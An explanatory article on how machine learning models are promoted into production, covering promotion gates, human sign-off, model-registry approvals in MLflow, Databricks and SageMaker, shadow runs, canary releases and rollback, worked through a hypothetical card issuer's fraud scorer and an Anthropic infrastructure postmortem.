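# Staged promotion gates and human sign-off in machine learning deployment

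## How does a machine learning model get from training into use?

A machine learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers give a training program many past cases, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. The trained model is a file, and someone must then decide whether to start using it for real customers. Organisations with many customers tend to make this decision in stages. They test the new version on stored data, run it beside the old version, give it a small share of live traffic, and keep the old version available in case something breaks. A *candidate* is a trained version that a team proposes for use but that does not yet serve every user. A *promotion gate* is a checkpoint that a candidate must pass on its way to full use.

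A hypothetical card issuer illustrates the gates in order. It handles a million payments a day. A model scores each payment for fraud risk, and the issuer declines payments above a certain score. Real products follow this pattern. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes models that compute a risk score for each payment in real time from hundreds of factors. The issuer retrains its model every week. Retraining on a fixed schedule is a common default in production, according to *When to Retrain* (2026), partly because there is little evidence on when a smarter approach would do better.

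### Why a model needs more stages than ordinary software

In ordinary software the code determines what the program does, so a team can check the code against a specification and be reasonably sure of the result. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, points out that the behaviour of a learned system depends on its data and trained parameters as well as its code. The issuer can run identical training code on two successive weeks of payments and get two scorers that treat the same purchase differently, and no reviewer will find the difference by reading the code. The team has to measure each scorer's behaviour on samples instead. Alenezi accordingly defines a validation gate as a procedure that estimates, from a finite sample, whether a system's measured qualities lie within agreed limits, which means that a pass has some chance of being wrong.

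Correct answers, or *labels*, also arrive late. The scorer must rate a payment immediately, but the issuer may learn that it was fraudulent only when the cardholder notices and complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the operator of one real system had blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Other papers give far longer delays. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes observation windows of 120 days or more as common in judging fraud models. The figures probably differ because blocking a card is quick and settling a disputed payment is slow. With a 120-day wait, the issuer will have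 trained seventeen more versions before it can fully evaluate this one.

A fraud scorer that nobody has touched gets worse as fraudsters change their methods. Engineers call this kind of change in the relation between inputs and correct answers *concept drift*. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from data corruption, an upstream fault that alters the inputs but leaves that relation the same. The two can look alike in the error rate, but retraining on fresh data repairs drift, whereas retraining on corrupted data builds the fault into the next version.

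### The scorer's route to full traffic

This week's candidate model has a new input, the distance between the shop and the cardholder's previous purchase, so the issuer puts the model through every stage.

The first stage is *offline evaluation*, in which the engineers test the candidate on stored data, without live users. They use a *holdout*, a set of stored payments with known labels that they kept out of training. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses a public card-fraud data set in which 0.173% of the payments are fraudulent. On that data, a model that cleared every payment would be 99.8% accurate but catch no fraud. The issuer therefore measures how much fraud the candidate catches at a fixed number of false alarms. The newest payments have no reliable labels yet, so the holdout has to stop some days or weeks before the present.

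The engineers then record the candidate in a *model registry*, a database of model versions with their files, origins, test results and approval status. The next step is *sign-off*, a recorded decision by a named person that the candidate may advance. In the example, the head of fraud analytics reads the test report and approves the candidate. An organisation can also place sign-off later in the sequence or require it more than once.

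In a *shadow run*, the candidate model, or *challenger*, scores copies of live payments, but nobody acts on its scores. The current model, the *champion*, still decides which payments to decline. Shadowing is usually the first step of deployment itself, according to *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls it standard practice at large transaction processors. It can be useful before any labels arrive. For example, if the new distance input is empty for every online purchase, the engineers can see odd scores accumulating within minutes.

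A *canary release* lets the candidate decide a small share of real traffic, say 1%. For this issuer that means 10,000 payments a day, including about 17 frauds at the rate in the public data set. If labels arrive as fast as the operator blocked cards in the 2022 measurements, the issuer will know of about five of those frauds a day later. The issuer can therefore tell quickly whether the candidate crashes, stalls or declines every payment, but needs longer to tell how well it catches fraud.

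The issuer runs an *online experiment*, or A/B test. It randomly assigns cardholders to the champion or the challenger and compares outcomes, such as money lost to fraud and genuine purchases declined. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the model, so a difference too large for chance is probably due to the model.

If the comparison favours the challenger, it moves to *full release*, where it takes all the traffic and becomes the champion. *Monitoring*, the checking of a model in use, continues for as long as the model serves. According to Sadeghian and colleagues, late labels put this work on two schedules, because inputs can be checked at once but accuracy can be checked only up to the newest labelled payment.

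When a check fails, the issuer can use *rollback*, which returns traffic to an earlier version of the model. Suppose the candidate was trained on a week of data in which a payment processor sent amounts in cents instead of euros. Retraining on the same data would reproduce the fault. Rollback takes the faulty version out of use, but someone still has to fix the data feed.

While a new model goes through these checks, the stale one keeps serving. Sadeghian and colleagues measured the effect on 13 data streams, using a score that counted correct predictions and subtracted penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. Their own policy sent every retrained model through a two-stage canary. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and rollback with it, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. This is evidence against gating routine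 updates that take few resources. But the score weighted all errors equally. For a card issuer, one hour of declining every customer could cost far more than the same number of mistakes scattered over a year.

### Stages in practice

The sequence above is a composite. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' writing, presents shadow runs, canaries, A/B tests and blue/green deployment as options to choose among according to context. In blue/green deployment, a team keeps two identical environments and switches traffic between them. The review's criteria include downtime, rollback time and cost.

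*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine learning engineers over the academic year 2021–2022. Ten of them described deployment in several stages. There were usually between one and four stages, with names that varied by organisation, including test, dev, canary, staging, shadow and A/B. Retraining ran automatically, but engineers personally reviewed the results and supervised each promotion, although the researchers had expected evaluation and deployment to be open to automation. Better accuracy was not enough for promotion. Mature teams agreed with their business colleagues on a product metric, such as click rate or customer churn, and promoted a change only if that metric improved.

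In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, the study's 2022 preprint by Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, a manager in advertising said that a full staged deployment could take several months, which made it urgent to drop weak ideas early. An engineer working on autonomous vehicles accepted the delay: "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad." These are engineers' descriptions of their own work, and 12 of the 18 were in the western United States, so the study is better evidence of how staged deployment works than of how common it is. Terminology was still unsettled in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), which is based on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. It reports that people in the pilot interviews understood even the word "deployment" differently.

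Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, published in October 2025, describes more recent practice at a large company. At the time, Uber's platform supported more than 400 active uses and ran over 20,000 training jobs a month, and teams retrained many of the models daily or weekly. Every training run produces a standard report for a readiness review. Tests against historical production data are mandatory, and candidates that pass then serve a small share of traffic. If error rates, response times or processor load cross a threshold, the platform rolls back automatically. Shadow runs covered over 75% of critical online uses, with 100% planned for the second half of 2025. Uber also scores groups of models on whether they have the right safeguards, including shadow runs, recent offline tests and active monitoring. It gives no figure for how many faulty candidates any stage has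 stopped.

Smaller teams work with fewer resources. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, two thirds of them in teams of ten people or fewer. Seventy per cent had encountered problems with deployed systems, most often with the correctness of a model's outputs, and many respondents still monitored by hand. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited in the paper, found that most production models were not monitored at all.

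### What a gate is for

A gate can serve three purposes, and evidence that it serves one says little about the others.

A promotion gate can detect faults in a candidate model. Offline evaluation and shadow runs exist mainly for this purpose, and their success is measured by the share of bad candidates they stop.

A canary release can limit exposure to a flaw even when it doesn't detect the flaw. Suppose a fraud scorer has a flaw that becomes visible only when labels arrive ten days later. After an immediate full release, the scorer would have handled ten million payments by then. In a canary release where it handled only 1% of payments, it would have handled 100,000.

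Sign-off can also assign responsibility. A named person has a reason to care about the decision beforehand and must answer for it afterwards, which may be worth having even when that person could not have found the fault. But a signature is not evidence that anyone checked carefully, and some organisations drop the manual step as their tools improve. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) adopts a five-level maturity scale from Microsoft, in which releases are manual at level 2 and automatic from level 3 upwards.

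A candidate model is good if it meets the agreed limits in actual use, and bad if it does not. Let *g* be the probability that a gate passes a good candidate and *b* the probability that it passes a bad one. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by *g*/*b*. When *g* and *b* are nearly equal, a pass barely changes those odds, so the gate fails at detection and is a *formality*. Suppose one candidate in ten is bad. If a gate passes 98% of the good candidates and 96% of the bad ones, 9.8% of the candidates it passes are bad. If it passes 95% of the good and 30% of the bad, the share falls to 3.4%.

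The overall pass rate therefore does not show whether a gate is a formality. A gate that approves 99 of 100 candidates may be excellent if the one it rejected was the only bad one. A gate that rejects half its candidates at random is a formality despite its low pass rate. Alenezi's condition for a statistically sound gate does not rule out formalities either, because it only sets an upper limit on *b*, and a gate that rejected everything would meet it. Estimating *b* requires candidates independently known to be bad, and few organisations will have many of those. A formality may still be worth keeping if it limits exposure or makes clear who is responsible, but passing it is not evidence of quality.

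The issuer's gates suit one candidate a week. If an automated system proposed three hundred a week and each sign-off took an hour of careful reading, the issuer would need seven or eight people who did nothing else. A separate 1% canary for each candidate would require three times the traffic that exists. The best of three hundred scores on one holdout will partly reflect luck, and the labels will take as long to arrive as before. Such systems are already in use. *AutoLR* (2026) reports 1,586 completed evaluations by an automated research system for recommendation models, with engineers keeping the authority over entry to live A/B tests and over full rollout. The main question about staged promotion is which gates will still detect faults, limit exposure or make someone answerable when candidates arrive by the hundred, and which will become formalities.

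## What does an approval in a model registry record and enforce?

When a reviewer approves a model, the registry records the decision in a database. Whether this keeps unapproved models out of use depends on the software that reads the database. Some serving systems check for an approval before they load a model, while others load whichever version someone has labelled as current.

Three widely used registries differ in what an approval records and enforces. MLflow is an open-source tool for tracking experiments and models. Databricks sells a data platform that includes a hosted version of MLflow's registry inside a permission system called Unity Catalog. SageMaker is the machine learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

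### The fields of an entry

A registry groups versions under a model name, such as `fraud_scorer`, and numbers them in order. MLflow's *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion* and AWS's *DescribeModelPackage* list the fields each system keeps for a version.

| Field | MLflow | SageMaker |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Number | Number within a model group |
| Model file | Address | Address and a content tag (ETag) |
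| Training run | Run identifier | Code repository and commit |
| Training data | Through the run, if logged | No dedicated field |
| Metrics | Values | Addresses and hashes of test reports |
| Labels | Tags and aliases | Up to 50 custom properties |
| Approval | No dedicated field; teams use a tag | Pending, approved or rejected, with a comment |
| People | Creator | Creator and last person to modify the entry |
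| Time | Creation and last update | Creation and last update |

A *hash*, or digest, is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte almost certainly changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same file. MLflow's list has no hash of the model file. SageMaker's ETag serves a similar purpose, since Amazon's storage service issues a new one when the contents change.

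Engineers have to record the link between a model and its training data themselves, unless they log the model through Databricks' feature store, which captures it automatically. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* shows a call that saves the training table's name and version with the run. Registering the model then adds this link to its registry entry.

Neither list has a field for the approver. MLflow records the user who created the version. SageMaker records the last person to modify the entry, who may be an engineer who corrected the description after the approval. An auditor therefore needs the event history to find out who approved a version. AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* describes such a history for approvals and stage changes. Databricks' older registry had an activity section for each version, but Databricks' *Migrate workflows and models to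 Unity Catalog* says the new registry has no equivalent section. The document advises teams to copy anything they want to keep into the description, where it can be edited.

### One promotion in MLflow

Suppose version 41 is the issuer's champion and this week's candidate becomes version 42. With the calls in MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, the promotion could go like this:

1. The training program logs the model under the name `fraud_scorer`. The name already exists, so MLflow creates version 42.
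2. The engineers evaluate version 42 and give it the tag `validation_status: pending`.
3. The head of fraud analytics reads the results and changes the tag to `approved`.
4. An engineer moves the alias `champion` from version 41 to version 42.
5. The scoring program asks for `models:/fraud_scorer@champion`. The next time its loading code runs, it gets version 42.

An *alias* is a movable name that points to one version. To roll back, the engineer points the alias back to version 41, without changing the scoring program. The call in step 4 takes a model name, an alias and a version number. It doesn't require an approval, and the tag from step 3 has no effect on it.

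Aliases replaced MLflow's four fixed stages (None, Staging, Production and Archived). A program that requested the Production model received the most recent version in that stage. Several versions could share a stage, whereas an alias belongs to a single version. Teams can also choose their own aliases, up to ten per model in Unity Catalog. MLflow deprecated the stage-based calls in version 2.9.0, and Databricks' *MLflow exception error when trying to migrate models from Workspace Model Registry* reproduces a warning that a future major release will remove stages. Unity Catalog already lacks them, so teams separate testing from production by creating a registered model for each environment and copying versions between them.

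In Databricks' older registry, a user could request a model version's transition to the Production stage, and a person had to approve the request. According to Databricks' documentation, the approver's API call named the version and the target stage and could include a comment. Open-source MLflow's call for changing stages took effect immediately, with no approval step. A team that moves from Databricks' stages to aliases alone therefore loses the approval step unless it builds another one.

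### Moving the pointer without an approval

Suppose that version 43 is the one trained on amounts in cents and is still tagged `pending`. An engineer wants to try it in the test environment but runs the alias command against the production model by mistake. The command requires only permission to move the alias, so `champion` now points to version 43. At its next load, the scoring program starts rating real payments with the faulty model. Version 42 is still tagged `approved`, and nobody has forged or deleted anything.

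In Unity Catalog, that permission belongs to the model's owner. Databricks points out that the people who can copy a version into production can also use aliases to choose which version is deployed there, and that teams need no other rules to govern promotion. This is convenient for a small team, but it means the approval tag informs colleagues without restricting deployment.

The issuer could make the scoring program refuse any version not tagged `approved`. That would have stopped the mistake with version 43, but it wouldn't stop an owner determined to release the version, because owners can normally set the tag too. The issuer could instead name version 42 by number in the scoring program. Changing the model would then require a code change, which a colleague can review but which also makes a rollback slower.

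Databricks allows programs to load only model versions whose registry status is `READY`, but a version reaches that status when its files finish uploading, so the status is no substitute for an approval.

### Does the serving system refuse unapproved versions?

SageMaker has a dedicated approval status for model versions, and changing it can trigger a deployment. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, in projects that use one of AWS's templates, changing a version from pending to approved starts an automatic deployment, and changing an approved version to rejected deploys the latest version that is still approved. A rejection can therefore work as a rollback, but the replacement may be a version that nobody has looked at since it was approved months ago, so approvers would be wise to withdraw old approvals.

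Outside the templates, the status may have less effect. AWS's *Deploy a Model in Studio* lists approved status as a requirement for deploying through SageMaker's graphical interface. AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry with Python* also tells engineers to approve a version first, but its sample code only passes the version's identifier to the service and creates an endpoint, the address to which programs send requests. AWS doesn't say there whether the service would reject an unapproved version. An issuer can find out in an afternoon by registering a harmless model, leaving it pending and trying to deploy it in every available way.

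Databricks makes approval one task in a sequence called a deployment job. In the simplest form described in Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs*, a new model version automatically triggers an evaluation, followed by an approval task and then deployment. The approval task fails on the first run because nobody has approved the version yet. The approver reads the metrics on the version's page and clicks a button, which sets a tag to `Approved` and restarts the job from the approval task. In Databricks' job definition, the deployment task depends on the approval task, so it can't start until the approval task passes. In August 2026, deployment jobs were in public preview, and Databricks called the approval mechanism experimental.

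Databricks' *approval* notebook checks whether the relevant tag on a model version is set to "approved", but not who set it or when. Someone could therefore set the tag by hand while the evaluation is still running, and the version would pass before there are any metrics to read. The notebook also raises the same error for versions awaiting review and versions a reviewer has rejected, so the job's failures don't show which ones were rejected.

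A deployment job controls only its own deployment task. If the issuer's scoring program loads models by alias, the engineer in the earlier example can still move `champion` to version 43 while the job waits for an approval. To prevent this, the issuer would have to allow only the job's account to move production aliases.

### Keeping the submitter and the approver apart

An engineer who built a model version has reasons to want it released, and may well also have permission to approve it. AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* divides approval permissions among three roles. A data scientist may approve a version in development and submit it for quality assurance. A quality assurance specialist may approve or reject it at that stage and submit it for production. Only the lead engineer may approve or reject it for production.

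An issuer copying these policies would need to check the stage names, because the description calls the middle stage "QA" but the sample code calls it "Staging", and a permission rule has to match the actual name. The policies also restrict the lifecycle stage, which is a different field from the approval status that triggers deployment in AWS's project templates, so an issuer that uses the templates needs to restrict both. The rules grant permissions by role and don't require the submitter and approver of version 42 to be different people, so somebody who holds both roles could submit and approve it.

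By default, Databricks requires an approver to have permission to tag the model and manage the job. A company can set stricter requirements with *governed tags*, which only chosen people may set. It can have one tag for its legal team and another for its security team, and can prevent the model's owner from approving. But the owner can also let other users create versions, and any of those users who belonged to the approving group could approve their own work, so the company would have to keep the two groups separate.

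Submitted code could also bypass the approver. Databricks warns that anyone who may create a model version can run arbitrary code in the deployment job, because the job loads and evaluates what they submit. If the job runs with the owner's permissions, that code could set the approval tag or move an alias itself. Databricks recommends running the job under a service account, an identity for a program, with minimal permissions. In the three-task job, that account still needs permission to deploy, so a more cautious issuer could evaluate candidates under one account and deploy them under another.

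For stronger separation, AWS suggests having one team train models in its own AWS account and a second team deploy them from a different account.

### Which file did the person approve?

Even when the right person has approved version 42, the approval may not be tied to a particular file. MLflow's entry records the model file's address, so if someone with access to the storage replaces the file there, the version number, metrics and approval tag stay the same. The software around the model can have a similar problem. SageMaker runs a model inside a container image, a package of the programs it needs. AWS accepts image names that end in either a tag, which can later point to a different image, or a digest, which identifies only one image.

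The issuer can use hashes to bind an approval to a file. Its pipeline computes the hash of version 42 before the evaluation, and the head of fraud analytics approves a record that includes this hash and the hash of the test report. When the scoring program loads a model, it computes the hash again and stops unless an approval lists that value. If someone moved the alias to version 43 without approval, or replaced the file behind version 42, the program would not load the new file. To get around this check, an insider would have to alter the list of approvals or the scoring program, and the issuer can restrict access to those more easily than to every alias and storage folder.

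This scheme conflicts with a common recommendation. MLflow and Databricks both advise mature teams to promote the training code from one environment to the next and retrain the model in each, instead of copying the finished model. The production model is then a new file with a new hash, so the head of fraud analytics' approval of the model trained in the test environment does not cover it. The issuer can require approval after the production training run, or treat the approval as covering the code and rely on automatic tests for the resulting file. Copying the finished model avoids this problem, and Databricks suggests it when retraining would be too expensive.

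### What lies outside the entry

The scorer's decisions also depend on things that the model file may not contain. The distance between the shop and the cardholder's previous purchase comes from *feature code*, a program that turns raw records into inputs for the model. If another team changes its output from kilometres to miles, a shop 100 kilometres away gets a distance of 62. The scorer then treats the shop as closer than it is, even though the approved file hasn't changed.

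The threshold for declining a payment often sits in a separate settings file. Suppose 2,000 of the day's million payments score above 0.9 and 10,000 score above 0.7. An analyst who lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 would make the issuer decline five times as many payments without changing the approved model version.

Systems built on language models have more of these outside parts. If the issuer runs a customer service assistant, its answers depend on the prompt, which is the instructions the software sends with each question, and on any documents that a search step retrieves. An employee who edits the refund policy in the document store changes what the assistant tells customers, but the registry entry for the language model would not record the edit.

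Engineers can include some of this in the entry. One MLflow example wraps a sentiment analyser and the code that prepares its inputs into a single model. The issuer could likewise package the distance calculation and the threshold with the scorer, so that changing either would produce a new version with a new hash. The issuer can also write the threshold into a tag, but the tag has no effect unless the scoring program reads the threshold from it. Live data is harder to include. The cardholder's previous purchase changes throughout the day, so an approval can cover how the issuer looks it up but not the values themselves.

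### When a script gives the approval

A team can automate the approval step. According to AWS, code can set the approval status based on an evaluation result, or the team can build the condition into its training pipeline. The issuer might automatically approve any candidate that catches at least 80% of fraud while flagging no more than 0.1% of genuine payments. Combined with one of AWS's project templates, such a rule could take a model from training to deployment without anyone looking at it. In documentation published by Microsoft for Azure, Databricks recommends automating deployment where possible, with appropriate checks, and describes manual approval as a procedure for teams that need one.

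The status is "Approved" whether a person or a script set it. The record of who modified the entry distinguishes the two only if the script has its own account. If it runs under an engineer's credentials, the registry will record the script's approvals as the engineer's. A sign-off requires a named person to make a decision about that candidate, so an approval set by a script is not a sign-off.

Such a rule can still be useful because it makes the offline test compulsory, but it doesn't detect anything the test missed. With the more selective gate in the earlier example, 3.4% of the candidates that passed were bad. That share stays the same if a script or a manager approves every candidate with a passing score. Human review can lower it only if the reviewer sometimes notices a problem that the test did not measure.

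The human decision is now made when someone writes the rule and chooses the 80% figure and the holdout, and someone can later edit the script. The issuer can ask the head of fraud analytics to sign the rule, store a hash of the signed text, and require a new signature for each revision. Every automatic approval can then record the version of the rule and the test report behind it. Both references fit in the approval comment field of SageMaker's entry, which holds up to 1,024 characters.

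Signing one rule takes far less time than signing three hundred candidates a week, but a mistake in the rule affects every candidate. If the rule's holdout includes the payments recorded in cents, the script may keep approving models with the same fault until someone corrects the data.

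## What do shadow runs, canary releases and rollback protect against?

An approval based on stored payments is weak evidence of how the scorer will behave in the live system, where requests arrive in bursts, inputs go missing and other programs depend on the scores. Shadow runs and canary releases test a candidate under those conditions, and rollback takes it out of use if it fails. All three work best against faults that show up quickly.

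### Comparing answers on copied requests

Suppose version 42 of the issuer's scorer is approved and version 41 is still the champion. For the shadow run, software sends version 42 a copy of each payment request and stores its score and response time beside version 41's. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, calls this copying *traffic teeing*.

Crashes and slow replies show up almost immediately, but the two versions can interfere with each other's measurements. If version 41 has just looked up a cardholder's previous purchase, the result may still be in a cache (a store of recent lookups) when version 42 needs the same result, making version 42 look faster than it would be on its own. Google warns that a shared cache can invalidate performance measurements in this way.

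The engineers can compare the scores by counting the payments on which the two versions would make different decisions. If there are 1,000 of these among the day's million, the versions' accuracy can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, because they make the same decision about every other payment. This rules out gross errors that version 41 doesn't share. But at the fraud rate in the public data set, a million payments include only about 1,730 frauds, so 1,000 disagreements could involve more than half of them. The engineers therefore need to look at the disagreements. If 900 are online purchases, the empty distance input is a likely cause.

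Disagreement between the old and new models doesn't show which one is wrong. Sadeghian and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the relation between inputs and correct answers reverses. A correct new model would then disagree with the stale one on almost every input, and a rule that aborted on high disagreement would discard the correct model. When labels are missing, their software aborts only if the new model gives the same answer to every input and disagrees strongly with the old model, whose answers still vary.

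Labels can settle some of the disagreements later. If version 41 clears a payment that version 42 would have declined, the cardholder's complaint, or lack of one, eventually indicates which version was right. The issuer may never learn whether a payment was genuine if version 41 declines it and version 42 would have cleared it, because the payment never happens and the issuer would have to ask the cardholder.

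Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured what a shadow run adds to earlier tests. They upgraded a simulated robot's skills over six rounds. During shadow runs, the old version of a skill controlled the robot while the new one received the same inputs, and software recorded where the two differed. They report that 40% of the regressions (changes that made something worse) were missed in isolated tests but found in shadow runs. The figure depends on the simulator and on the faults the researchers chose to include, so it may not apply to a card issuer.

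### User responses and side effects

Users don't see a shadow model's output, so a shadow run gives no evidence of how they would respond to it. If an online shop's current recommender shows a customer shoes while the shadow model suggests tents, the shop can check that the tents are in stock, but it can't learn whether the customer would have bought one.

Chat systems have the same problem from the second message onwards. Suppose a customer asks the issuer's assistant about a refund. The current model outputs an explanation of the policy, while the shadow model outputs a request for a transaction number. The customer's next message responds to the explanation, so the shadow model never receives the number. Engineers can compare the two models' individual replies, but they need an online experiment to see how the shadow model's conversation would have gone.

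A shadow model must also not take real actions. If the assistant can issue refunds, a shadow copy with the same access would pay each one twice. Engineers replace the refund service with a *stub*, a stand-in that records the request and returns a fake confirmation without moving money. Google describes a similar danger with artificial traffic sent to a billing system, which might start charging real customers. Avoiding the dangerous code makes the test safe but leaves that code untested. Likewise, if the stub confirms every refund, the shadow run won't show how the assistant responds when the payment system rejects one.

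### Splitting live traffic

The issuer might begin the canary release by sending 1% of its cardholders to version 42. The others stay on version 41 and form what Google calls the *control*.

Splitting by cardholder would be wiser than splitting by payment. When version 42 wrongly declines a payment, the cardholder will probably try again, and if the second attempt goes to version 41, the canary's mistake affects the control's figures. *Canary Release* (2014) mentions other ways to choose the first users, including starting with employees, one region or one brand. These are easy to arrange, but an issuer's employees may shop differently from its customers, which would make the comparison with the control harder to interpret.

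The control has to run at the same time as the canary. Google warns that comparing a system before and after a change is risky, because time is one of the biggest sources of variation. For a Monday release, this might mean comparing a weekend with a working day.

Engineers also need separate figures for the canary and the existing version. In Google's worked example, a release that fails 20% of its requests receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service rises to only 1%, which might look like ordinary noise, but the fault is obvious when each version is plotted separately. The measurement period also matters, because if a canary lasts 30 minutes and the metric is errors per hour, the metric includes errors from before the canary started.

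Google recommends ranking canary metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using perhaps no more than a dozen. For a simple web service, it prefers error codes and response times to processor use, which can rise without affecting users. A noisy metric causes false alarms, and operators may respond by ignoring the canary or turning it off.

The release then widens in steps. The issuer might go from 1% of traffic to 5% and then to 25%. The first step relies on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, while later steps include enough traffic to measure subtler problems. At each step, software compares the canary with the control. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the software stops the release and restores the old version, or calls an engineer. Rarer failures require more traffic for a reliable comparison.

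A comparison can miss a fault that affects both groups. If version 42 overloads a database that version 41 also uses, both will slow down and the difference between them may stay small. Google therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a maximum response time for the whole service.

### A fast wrong answer

*Health metrics*, such as error codes, response times and memory use, show whether a service is responding, but a model can respond normally and still give wrong answers. For example, version 43 was trained on amounts in cents but receives them in euros in live use, so every payment looks a hundred times smaller than it should. If large amounts are a sign of fraud, the model's scores will be too low and fraud will go through. Every health metric will still look normal, because the model returns a valid number within milliseconds.

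The issuer could catch this fault by also monitoring the scores. If the control declines 0.2% of payments, the engineers would expect about 20 declines a day in a 1% canary, and they would notice if there were only two. But a model that declined the expected number of payments and chose the wrong ones would also pass this check. The issuer has to wait for complaints and fraud labels to detect that.

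### How much harm gets through?

A simple formula estimates the cost of waiting:

expected harmful events = request rate × canary share × failure rate × (time to detect + time to roll back)

Suppose version 42 wrongly declines an extra 2% of payments. If the issuer processes a million payments a day and the canary handles 1% of them, the canary causes 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200 extra wrongful declines a day. If the issuer takes 11 hours to notice and one hour to roll back, the total is 100 wrongful declines. An immediate full release with the same delays would have caused 10,000.

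Google's calculation relies on the same proportionality and assumes that traffic is steady and that detection takes about as long with a canary as without one. The last assumption is reasonable when the delay comes from waiting for fraud labels, but an alarm that needs a certain number of failures takes longer to go off in a small canary. Suppose the issuer's alarm goes off after 50 wrongful declines. That takes six hours in the 1% canary and under four minutes in a full release, but 50 customers are affected before the alarm in either case. The canary helps mainly during the hour of rollback, when it adds about eight wrongful declines, compared with about 830 in a full release.

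A canary also has to last long enough for someone to discover the fault. Suppose only labels can reveal the fault, and they take ten days to arrive. If the issuer keeps version 42 at 1% for all ten days, it wrongly declines about 2,000 payments. If it moves to full release after one quiet day, it wrongly declines about 180,000, compared with 200,000 without a canary, so the one-day canary prevents only about a tenth of the wrongful declines.

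The formula counts events but does not account for their severity. Google's calculation covers only a service's availability and explicitly excludes incidents such as data leaks. A low expected count would provide little reassurance about a candidate that could expose customers' card numbers.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which detection took weeks. Three separate faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude language models in August and September 2025.

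| Fault | Start | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | Claude sometimes could not choose the likeliest next word | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

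The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A fault in a small share of requests can thus affect a large share of users, because each user sends many requests.

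Anthropic's usual process includes benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers, and deployment to small canary groups. The company doesn't say whether each faulty change went through a canary, so we can't tell from this case how often canaries miss such faults. Anthropic does explain why its evaluations missed them. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid part of the damage from the tests. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

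Users' reports led to the investigation. Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Continuous evaluation would help with a fault like the routing one, which grew worse more than three weeks after it began.

The third fault also shows that rollback has the advantage of not requiring a diagnosis. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

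### What should a rollback restore?

Anthropic attributes all three problems to its infrastructure. Switching to an earlier Claude model would not have fixed the misconfigured servers, so a team that can restore only the model file can't reverse every bad release.

Alenezi treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback, which consists of the code, a data snapshot, the feature definitions, the model file, the prompt and the runtime environment. Moving the `champion` alias from version 42 back to version 41 restores only the model file, which is enough if nothing else changed with it.

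A partial rollback could break the issuer's customer service assistant. Its search step uses an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An index stores the lists for all of the issuer's documents. A new embedding model produces different numbers, so the engineers rebuild the index when they release one. If they later restore the old model but keep the new index, the assistant will compare unrelated numbers. It will find irrelevant documents and may write fluent answers from them, while its health metrics stay normal.

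One remedy is to record the model, prompt, index and other parts under a single release number and restore them together. Blue/green deployment makes this easy because it keeps the complete earlier system available, although Google notes that it takes twice the resources. Databases need separate attention because the old software may be unable to read what the new version wrote. *Canary Release* recommends a database that supports both versions during the rollout.

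Teams can also check before a release that rollback will work. Qin and colleagues built software that tests whether the old version of a skill still loads and whether the monitors still detect known failures. Even so, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the simulated cases in which a new version deteriorated after activation. Rehearsing a rollback seems worthwhile even when the procedure looks simple.

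### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback changes future decisions, but it doesn't recover money that version 43 let a fraudster take or help a traveller whose card failed at a hotel desk. For actions like these, the issuer needs protection beforehand, such as a limit on the size of a refund that the assistant can issue without a person's approval.

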